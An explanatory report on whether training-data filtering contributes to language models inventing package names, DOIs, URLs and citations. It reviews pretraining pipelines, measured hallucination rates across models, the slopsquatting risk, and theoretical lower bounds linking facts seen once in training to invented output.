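# How training data filtering affects language models' recall of package names, citations and other exact identifiers

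## What data cleaning does, and why exact identifiers are a special case

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a passage. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it processes billions or trillions of words taken mainly from the public web. Raw web text contains menus, advertising, spam and many copies of the same pages, so developers clean the collection, known as the corpus, before training starts.

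Models trained on cleaned data answer many factual questions correctly, but they also cite papers that do not exist and tell programmers to install software that nobody has written. These errors often involve strings that must be correct to the last character, and some cleaning steps delete or alter such strings. Whether cleaning contributes to the errors is an open question.

### Pretraining and closed-book recall

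Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain, the model produces a probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens before it. During pretraining, software compares this distribution with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, to make that token more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that training minimises as

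L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)],

where x is a piece of training text and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it. The formula has no separate term for facts. A digit in a DOI (digital object identifier, the permanent code of a publication) counts like any other token, and text that cleaning has removed does not count at all.

Closed-book recall means answering from the trained weights alone, without search or other tools. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), an early paper on the task, describes it as requiring a model to have "memorized" the knowledge it needs. A model can fail to recall an answer even when the answer was in its training data. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested small open models on questions whose answers had been located in the training data. One model with 1.9 billion weights answered about 20% of a set of Google search questions correctly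 from memory, and 47% when the prompt included the relevant passage from the training data. A model with a search tool can likewise look up a DOI, so any harm from cleaning should appear mainly in closed-book answers.

### The usual order of cleaning

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been running since 2007. The steps usually come in this order:

1. Extraction turns each page's HTML code into plain text and discards boilerplate such as navigation bars.
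2. Heuristic rules, which are fixed tests such as a minimum length, remove spam, gibberish and pages in unwanted languages.
3. Deduplication removes repeated documents and passages, to make training more efficient and reduce memorisation.
4. A quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, picks out the text that developers expect to be most useful.
5. Masking deletes or replaces personal data, such as e-mail addresses, to protect privacy.
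6. Rewriting, an optional step, uses a language model to repair or expand documents so that other models learn more from them.
7. Mixing sets the proportions of web pages, code, papers and other sources, and how often the best documents repeat.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives unusually detailed figures for its data cleaning. The web pipeline began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Heuristic rules cut these to 38.8 billion. Deduplication then removed exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which left 9.7 billion. A classifier sorted the remainder into 20 quality tiers within each of 24 topics, and the final mix favored the higher tiers. In one example from the report, the lowest 40% of the data is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. A DOI's exposure count, the number of times the model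 meets it in training, therefore depends on the text it appears in as well as on how often people have written it down.

This order is a convention, and developers depart from it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) follows it, with extraction, rule-based filtering, deduplication and then model-based filtering. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, puts masking and quality classification before deduplication. Penedo and colleagues masked e-mail and IP addresses last. The steps also overlap. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a language model does the masking by rewriting passages with "safe, generic substitutes".

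For exact identifiers, the important distinction is between cleaning that selects text and cleaning that changes it. *Data Darwinism* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) arranges data processing into ten levels. The lower levels mostly use rules and classifiers to select which text to keep. From the fifth level up, generative models change the text, first by removing noise (in which Qin and colleagues include metadata) and then by adding explanations. A filter that selects whole documents either keeps a DOI intact or removes it, but a model that rewrites text could also replace it with a different one.

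Developers have good reason to clean training data because it raises scores on the benchmarks they use. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to compare processing choices, changing only the data within each comparison. Better extraction and basic filtering both improved results. Their eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU, test common sense, reasoning and academic knowledge, mostly through multiple-choice questions. None tests whether a model can reproduce a DOI or a package name, so a step that damaged identifiers while improving general ability would have counted as an improvement.

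### What makes an identifier exact

An exact identifier is a string that is wrong if one character is wrong, such as a package name, DOI, URL, version number or page range. Exact identifiers differ from most other knowledge in that a model cannot work them out by reasoning, a nearly correct one is useless, and their regular formats make false ones look real.

Someone who understands arithmetic can work out a sum they have never seen, but understanding a paper's argument doesn't help them work out its page numbers. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. In their formal model, each question has one correct answer drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question, so knowing a thousand answers doesn't help with the next. Their main example is birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for each correct one. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday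 three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Real identifiers are arbitrary to different degrees. The digits of a DOI can be almost impossible for a model to predict, while programmers usually choose package names that describe what the software does, which makes the names easier to guess and wrong guesses harder to spot.

A paraphrase of a finding can still be true, but a small change to an exact identifier makes it wrong. For example, swapping the last two digits of the DOI 10.2196/80371 produces a string of the same form that leads to another article or to nothing. The original DOI belongs to *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. Among 141 citations that matched a real publication, the DOI was wrong in 38% of those that gave one. The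 volume number was wrong in 30%, the year in 23% and the journal in 15%. Authors and titles were also wrong in only about 15%, but those two figures understate the model's errors because a citation counted as real only if its authors and title closely matched an existing work. This criterion does not explain the gap between DOI and journal errors, which is consistent with a model inferring a likely journal from the topic but having to remember a DOI. The evidence is limited, however, to one older model and six short literature reviews.

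An invented package name can look convincing. npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, has jscodeshift, a tool for changing source code automatically, and react-codemod, a set of such changes for the React library. It had no react-codeshift until January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes finding that name in 237 code repositories, in instructions for AI agents to install it, and registering it before an attacker could. Eriksen traced the name to a batch of files written by a language model and thinks the model had merged the two real names. Nobody has checked that explanation against the model's training data, but the invented name follows the same naming pattern as the real ones.

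Citations can also be well-formed but false. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports invented references in which each field looks correct but the combination matches no publication. A false citation can also contain a real identifier that belongs to another work. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One of them, supposedly about a method of "few-shot learning", carried a working number from the preprint server arXiv that belongs to *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey with a different title and different authors. In the GPT-4o study by Linardon and colleagues, 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented citations led to real but unrelated articles. Checking a citation therefore requires confirming that its identifier belongs to the cited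 work, as well as that it exists.

Some of these errors are systematic, meaning they recur across samples, prompts or models, while random errors vary from one attempt to the next. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) repeated prompts that had produced invented package names, and about 45% of the names came back every time. Confabulation commonly means the same as hallucination, a false but plausible output given as fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits the word to wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. That narrower definition excludes a package name that returns on every attempt, so the wider one suits identifiers better. Recurrence alone does not reveal the cause, which could be a strong naming pattern, a false string in the corpus or a gap left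 by a filter.

### The hypothesis and its three links

Cleaning could lead a model to invent identifiers in three steps. First, cleaning removes identifiers at a higher rate than other text. Second, the model recalls those identifiers less well because they appear less often in its training data. Third, when asked for an identifier it cannot recall, the model generates a plausible string instead of abstaining, that is, saying that it does not know. Each step needs its own evidence, because any one can fail while the others hold. No known study traces a single filter through all three steps to one class of invented identifier.

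Some cleaning steps clearly remove identifiers. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), for example, deletes every URL from the extracted text. For other steps, it is far from obvious that the model sees fewer identifiers, even though *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that a full set of standard filters leaves only about 2% of the text in Common Crawl. A developer who trains on a fixed number of tokens draws them from whatever text survives, so if identifiers make up the same share of the text before and after filtering, the model will see about as many of them as before. A filter that discards spam and keeps journal articles might even raise the number. However, deduplication can leave the overall share of identifiers unchanged while removing most repetitions of a particular DOI.

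Fewer exposures tend to go with worse recall. In the two larger model sizes that Gu and colleagues tested, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty training documents as for answers found in one to five. These were answers to general questions, though, and frequent answers may be easier for other reasons too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper, links unavoidable hallucination to facts that appear exactly once in the training data. It finds "no statistical reason" for hallucination in facts that tend to appear more often, such as references to books and articles. If most references still appear several times after cleaning, the hypothesis is much weaker for citations, except for those that cleaning reduces to a single mention or none.

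A model that can't recall a fact can decline to answer instead of inventing one. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit, so a model tuned to score well learns to guess. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) suggests that masking names in training text can encourage models to abstain. It compares matched pairs of models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text in which placeholders replaced the names of people, places and other entities. Closed-book recall collapsed in the models trained on masked text, but when given retrieved passages, these models abstained more often than their counterparts, in 17% of cases against 10% on one set of trivia questions.

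That result shows that less memorised knowledge can go together with more caution, but it does not settle whether the same holds for identifiers. The researchers left numbers and dates in place, measured abstention when the model had passages to consult, and masked names in the questions as well as in the training text. Ordinary cleaning is also patchier, and may remove one paper's DOI but leave thousands of others, from which the model can still learn what a DOI looks like. A model that knows the format but not the particular value seems more likely to invent one than a model that has rarely seen the format, though this is inferred rather than measured.

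Factors other than filtering may also explain poor recall. Many identifiers were rare on the web before any cleaning, and a paper that only two pages mention would be hard to recall from any corpus. Model size may also matter. The smallest model that Gu and colleagues tested, with 561 million weights, answered almost nothing from memory and did no better on frequent answers. Post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a model's behaviour, can teach a model to guess or to decline to answer, whatever the corpus contained.

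Models may also produce false identifiers because the training corpus contains them, and here cleaning might help. Ansari found that one of the invented NeurIPS references had already appeared, word for word, in the first version of another preprint, and was later corrected there. The model may have learned the error from that reference list, or from a copy of it, instead of making it up. If so, a filter that dropped the list would have removed the source of the error, but also all the correct references in the list.

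## How often models invent package names and citations

Most measurements of invented identifiers cover package names and citations, because researchers can check both against public registries and databases. Published rates range from under 1% to almost 95%. Models sometimes do differ that much, but the studies also use different methods. Some calculate the rate per name and others per answer, and their standards for how closely a citation must match a real paper vary.

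### Package names in 2024

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) set the baseline for later work. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from installation commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages the task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing in January 2024 from the main registry for its language, which is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

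The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for the open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

When the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens did not reduce the errors, which suggests that an invented name is often a model's most probable continuation. But 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models.

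The team also tested some simple explanations for the invented names. Packages that PyPI later deleted, whose names a model might have learned, accounted for only 0.17% of the invented Python names. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Errors of one or two characters could explain at most 13.4%, and nearly half of the names were at least six single-character changes away from the closest real package name.

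Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, tested 11 models from 2024 and counted the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package. That share ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%, depending on the model and the programming language. The average rate was higher for Rust, whose registry held about 170,000 packages, than for JavaScript, whose registry held 3.4 million. Krishna and colleagues point out that a guessed name is more likely to exist in a crowded registry, so a low rate can reflect lucky guesses as well as good recall. Coding models had a higher average rate than general models, although the general group contained more of the large models. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not tell whether the amount of training text in each language mattered.

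### Package names in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures. For that version, Churilov rechecked the package names against the live registries and removed several kinds of false alarm, such as correct import statements.

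| Model | Invented share of all package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

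All five models' rates per mention lie between GPT-4 Turbo's rate in 2024 and that year's average for commercial models. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, now falls among those of the commercial models. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

The comparison with 2024 is approximate. Churilov took package names from the code and from installation commands, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list them. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower the rates. Every model also made more errors on the prompts written by a language model than on the Stack Overflow questions, so the overall figure depends on the proportion of each.

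Churilov suggests several reasons why the rates are now so close. One is that developers may have curated the package references in training data almost as thoroughly as they can. On this view, curation reduces invented names, the opposite of what the filtering hypothesis predicts. Churilov did not test the idea, and the models' developers have not published the data needed to test it.

### Names that all five models invent

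All five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. Of the 104, 54 differ from a registered package name by one added, missing or changed character, and 81 differ by at most two. Some of these near matches may be coincidences, since the two registries hold about five million names.

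Churilov offers two explanations for the shared names. One is that model developers collect similar public web pages for training, and tutorials on those pages may refer to a package by its module name or an informal name instead of the name that installs it. Python programmers import the module cv2, for example, but install it as opencv-python. The other is that models may extend a naming convention too far. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules with names such as @ember/service, which look like separate npm packages but come only inside Ember's main package. Four of the 104 names are of this kind.

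A stricter filter might remove a wrong name that a model learned from tutorials, but a name the model built from a convention may never have appeared anywhere. Of the 1,005 names that DeepSeek V3.2 or GPT-5.4-mini invented, 344 were invented by both, the largest overlap of any pair of models. Churilov writes that shared training data or convergent naming could account for the overlap, and that the study cannot distinguish between them.

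Recurring names also create a security risk called slopsquatting. An attacker registers a name that models often invent and uploads malicious code, which runs on the computers of people who install the package on a model's advice. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (about 1%) had been registered, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names had become public by accident, but people registered names from it no more often than other names, though the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

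The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A model that gives such a name may be recalling old text accurately, because the package did exist.

### Citations that match no paper

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten small and mid-sized models without search access for references in four academic fields, then looked up 69,557 citations in three bibliographic databases. The share with no match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

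These figures depend heavily on the matching rule. Naser scored each citation from 0 to 100 for the similarity of its title, authors and year to a real record, and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. With a cutoff of 65, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%. A language model with web search checked 75 of the citations that scored between the two cutoffs and found that 71 were real. The lower range is a better estimate of how often the cited paper does not exist, because the higher one includes many real papers that the models described inaccurately.

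All ten models invented citations more often when Naser asked for recent papers than when he asked for influential ones. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the reported rates for both requests are far above the paper's overall rate of about 42%, and Naser does not explain why. Some of the other prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from. If the overall rate includes those answers, it understates how often the models invent citations from memory.

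Newer models were not always better. Under the strict rule, OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have filtered or deduplicated the newer model's training data in a way that removed academic metadata, that safety training may have changed how the model handles requests for references, or that nobody at the company tested citation accuracy. The first explanation is very close to the filtering hypothesis, but it is speculation, because Naser has no data to decide between the three.

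Yet Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented package names per mention among Churilov's five models, so its problem with citations did not extend to all exact identifiers. Both results are consistent with a filter that removed reference lists but left code alone, or with a change in post-training that affected only requests for references.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and found invalid citation rates from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, judging each citation by its title alone. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 45.8% in this audit and either 33.5% or 11.8% in Naser's, depending on the cutoff, so the rates are more useful for comparisons within a study than between studies. The prompt can also cause errors. Every citation Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, mostly because the model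 made up titles by combining parts of the examples in its prompt.

In the same study, the share of invalid citations rose with the publication year the models gave, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. Filtering cannot explain the highest rates, because all 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, and many papers from 2025 appeared too late to be in their training data.

### Invented references in published papers

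Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented citations in research papers. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints, and PubMed Central, which holds journal articles. Even before ChatGPT, some references matched no known title because of typing errors and gaps in the databases. The researchers treated that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models.

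The four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025, a projection from data that ended in August. In that month, invented citations made up 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The estimate covers only titles that do not exist, so a real paper with a wrong DOI does not count. It reflects authors' behavior as well as models' errors, because it depends on how many authors use a model for references and how many check the results.

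Checks before publication catch few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the journal versions. They warn that developers train new models on the same open collections, so later models may learn the false citations.

### Wrong fields and broken links

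A citation can name a real paper and still give the wrong identifiers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* using BibTeX entries, the structured records many scientists use to build their reference lists. For each of 931 papers, they gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and leading authors and asked for the full entry. All three models could search the web.

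The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. The author field was among the most accurate, at 91.1%, but the researchers checked only the first author's surname, which the prompt had already supplied. The year was right in 88.3% of cases, the page range in 77.5%, the DOI in 75.5% and the issue number in 72.0%. Accuracy across all fields fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

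Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of all fields and invented 1.8%, and the remaining errors were partly correct values or values from another paper. For DOIs, the models abstained by leaving the field blank 16.0% of the time, about twice as often as they gave a wrong DOI (about 8.5%). Page ranges had the highest rate of invention, at 4.5%.

Incorrect entries either had a single wrong field or had the wrong author, venue and DOI together because the model had described a different paper. When the researchers fetched the publisher's record with a conventional lookup program and had the models revise their entries against it, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

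Links are harder to judge, because real pages disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a link as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Across ten systems with web search, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. The deep-research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches to write a long report, had the highest rate. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, so long reports do not necessarily contain many invented links.

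The other eight systems answer after a single round of search. For four of them, all OpenAI models, none of the failed links had an archived copy. A system that copies links from search results should occasionally return a page that no longer exists. Rao and colleagues therefore suspect that these models composed some URLs themselves, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

The archive is incomplete, so a real page it never captured would also count as invented. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which uses a similar test, describes links that fail it as "likely, rather than definitively, hallucinated". Every system in the BibTeX and link studies could search, so the error rates combine failures of memory with failures of retrieval and are only indirect evidence about closed-book recall.

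### Which errors are systematic

Invented package names often recur as exactly the same string, within one model and sometimes across several, while invented citations seldom do. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the citations that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Xu and colleagues also found that real citations were more stable across runs than invented ones. Package names may recur more partly because they are shorter. They usually combine a few common words, so separate attempts can produce the same one, whereas a title with authors and a journal allows far more combinations.

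Citation errors are more common for recent papers than for older ones, and for DOIs than for authors. They also vary by field. Under Naser's strict rule, the rate was 50.1% in structural engineering and 26.6% in language processing and AI.

Filtering could contribute to all of these patterns, but each could also occur without it. Filtering may explain why a model lacks the right string, but not which wrong string it produces instead. A model can produce a wrong name by following a naming convention, whether or not a filter removed the real one from its training data.

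The wrong string may also come from the training text. Xu and colleagues found the same garbled title for a real paper, on a method called AugMix, in 16 conference papers. Google Scholar listed 220 citations under the garbled title. A model that reproduced it would be recalling its training data correctly.

Agreement between models is just as ambiguous. Similar filters could leave similar gaps in developers' corpora, but developers also start from much the same web, where some identifiers were already rare or absent. Between 77% and 92% of the real papers that the models cited in Naser's audit were open access, compared with roughly half of the literature overall. This is consistent with models best recalling papers that were freely available online, and that availability differed before any filtering.

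Further training can also change error rates without any change to the pretraining corpus. Spracklen and colleagues trained DeepSeek Coder on its own and other models' valid answers, and its rate of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a coding test fell by half. The method in *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) reduced invented packages by 88% without that loss. It repeatedly prompts a model, checks the package names in its answers against the registry, and trains the model to make false names less probable and real names more probable.

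Models can also generate package names that they would identify as invented if asked. In the 2024 study, three of the four models tested could tell real Python packages from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy. Some invented names therefore result more from how a model answers a request than from gaps in its training data. The study left open how pre-processing the training data affects invented names. Testing this would require models that differ only in how their developers cleaned the data.

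## How exposure count decides between recall and invention

Filtering leads a model to invent identifiers only if lower exposure weakens recall and the model then invents an identifier instead of abstaining. The evidence that recall depends on exposure is strong for general facts but weaker for identifiers. Whether a model invents an answer when it lacks a fact depends heavily on post-training.

### How recall rises with exposure

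Much of the later work builds on *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each question in datasets such as TriviaQA, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. Accuracy rose with that count in models of up to 176 billion weights, and the paper reports both correlational and causal evidence for the relationship. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that few training documents support. *RPDR* (2026), citing earlier studies, still describes rare facts as a weakness and adds that models tend to confuse them with more popular ones.

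Counting the documents that mention a paper and its author would overstate a model's exposure to an identifier such as the paper's DOI. Many of those documents do not give the DOI, so its exposure count is lower than the title's. A cleaning step can also reduce one count without changing the other.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a sufficiently trained model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. A model with 7 billion weights could therefore hold 14 billion bits, more than the researchers estimate is in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Reaching that capacity takes about 1,000 exposures to each piece of knowledge. With only 100 exposures, details of the model's design also affect how much it stores. One such detail is the gated MLP, a common variant of the network's internal layers, which made no difference at 1,000 exposures.

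A rough calculation suggests that too few exposures will limit recall before capacity does. A string of eight random digits takes about 27 bits to specify, so 100 million such strings would need 2.7 billion bits, about a fifth of the capacity of the 7-billion-weight model. But if each string took ten tokens and appeared 1,000 times, the strings would fill a trillion tokens of training text. No developer would devote that much text to identifiers, so most identifiers will appear far less often than they would need to for the model to reach its full capacity.

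In the same paper's experiments, the model's capacity for useful knowledge fell significantly when the training data also included "junk", meaning text without valuable knowledge. A filter that removes junk could therefore improve recall of the identifiers that remain, even if it deletes others. The net effect on any particular DOI depends on whether the filter keeps the pages that contain it.

### Which parts of a citation a model recalls

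Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied how exposure affects recall of citations. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 results by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4.1's training data, so Niimi used each paper's citation count on Google Scholar as a stand-in for its exposure count.

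For 81 citations to real papers, Niimi measured how closely the model's version resembled the correct one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75). A curve fitted to the data has its midpoint at about 90 citations. Above roughly 1,000 citations, the scores clustered near 1, and Niimi set a second threshold at 1,248, the lowest count in that cluster.

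Neither number reliably shows how many exposures a model needs. The sample is small, covers one model and one discipline, and contains only papers that the model mentioned. Citation counts are also only a rough measure of exposure. A citation adds an exposure only if the citing paper's reference list is in the training data, and a single list may appear there several times. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, but GPT-4.1's knowledge ends in June 2024, so some citations came too late to affect the model. An earlier paper, Niimi (2025), *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, reports the same correlation but analyses the same 100 citations, so it adds no independent support.

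Some errors also occur well above the second threshold. The paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation had 12,218 citations, yet GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, the wrong journal and the pages 945–963 instead of 9459–9474. That citation still scored 0.816 for similarity, because the measure compares the overall meaning of two texts and wrong digits lower the score only slightly. The correlation of 0.75 therefore reflects accuracy on titles and names more than on exact identifiers.

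Niimi's separate analysis of each field in the 68 partly wrong citations is more useful here. Accuracy rose with citation count for every field except the year, but not equally:

| Field | Correlation with log citation count |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

Recall of titles and first authors improved steadily from fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals stayed mostly wrong until about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to titles and first authors appearing in all kinds of text, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. If that is right, removing reference lists during data cleaning would eliminate most of a model's exposure to page numbers but leave much of its exposure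 to titles.

The result for years is less convincing. Niimi concludes that the model rarely memorises a paper's year and instead guesses a typical period for the topic. But the prompt asked for recent papers and contained a sample record dated 2023, and GPT-4.1 gave 2023 in all four of the faulty citations that Niimi sets beside the correct versions. It may have copied the year from the sample. A wrong year can then produce a wrong volume, as when GPT-4.1 moved a 2020 article from volume 63 of *Communications of the ACM* to volume 66, the volume for 2023.

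The same citation also had the wrong title. The article, on a technique called generative adversarial networks, had 19,612 citations, but GPT-4.1 added a subtitle that reads like the title of a survey. Several well-known papers on the subject have similar titles, and Niimi thinks the model merged them. High exposure therefore helps less when similar records also have high exposure.

### The lower bound on invention

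A theoretical result explains why a model that has seen many facts only once should produce false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The terms have these meanings:

- g(H) is the hallucination rate, the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- MF is the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by n, the number of training documents.
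- Mis is miscalibration, the distance between the model's probabilities and real frequencies. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the statements to which it gives a certain probability have, on average, that same probability in real text.
- s measures how rare true statements are. There are at least e^s false statements for every true one.
- δ is the largest probability with which the bound can fail.

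The proof uses a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20% of the observations in a large sample are of things that occur only once, then about 20% of future observations will be of things not in the sample. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that were not in its training data. The training data do not show which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that output is false.

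If a corpus has a million documents with one fact each, and 200,000 facts appear only once, its monofact rate is 20%. If we assume that miscalibration is 3%, that there are a million false statements for every true one, and that δ is 1%, the last two terms of the formula come to 0.03% and about 0.6%. At least 16.3% of the facts that the model generates will then be false.

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear only once divided by the number of documents, not by the number of distinct facts. Suppose that in 100 documents, 20 facts appear once each and eight facts appear ten times each. The rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 distinct facts, or 71%, appear only once.

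The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data contain no errors, and that the documents are independent samples from a source that does not change. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt and, most importantly, that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. DOI digits come fairly close to meeting this last condition, but package names do not, because naming conventions make some unseen names much more likely to exist than others.

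Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For these models, the minimum error rate depends on the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. The correction for sample size is about 12 percentage points for a million examples but half a point for a billion, so the result is most informative for very large corpora. They also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, so a high share of facts that appear once doesn't force much more invention than the minimum.

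### How cleaning changes the monofact rate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* predicts that few references appear only once, because even papers that nobody cites are usually listed on their authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. That argument is about mentions on the web, but a model learns only from those that remain after data cleaning.

If every DOI in a collection appears ten times and a filter deletes 90% of the mentions at random, about 35% of the DOIs disappear. Another 39% or so appear exactly once, which raises the monofact rate from zero to that level. Real filters do not delete at random, and the pages that list a paper may be more or less likely to survive than other pages, so the example shows only how easily random deletion can turn repeated facts into rare ones.

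The paper also allows for several types of fact, each with its own monofact rate and lower bound. The pressure to invent can therefore apply to an article's page range but not to its title, if the title appears on many pages.

Cleaning can also lower the monofact rate while making recall worse. If a filter removed every fact that appeared only once, the rate would fall to zero and the formula would no longer imply any invention. But the model would have no chance to learn those facts, and users would still ask about them. The extended bound assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where that assumption fails. Judging a filter therefore requires counting both the identifiers it removed entirely and those it left with a single mention.

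### Unseen strings that turn out to be real

A model can also produce a string that was not in its training data and happens to be correct. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true with one in which the training data make some more plausible than others. A model that draws on the more plausible statements produces both discoveries and false statements. If each of these statements has a 50% chance of being true, the model will produce on average one discovery for every hallucination.

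The researchers tested the theory by fine-tuning two open-weight models on small, specialised datasets. In one task, the models had to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. A monofact in this task was a combination of chemical elements that appeared in only one training example. The training sets were equal in size, but their monofact rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The higher the rate, the more often the models gave the exact formula of a material that was added to the database after the snapshot used for training. The models also made more discoveries at higher monofact rates in a second task, editing DNA sequences.

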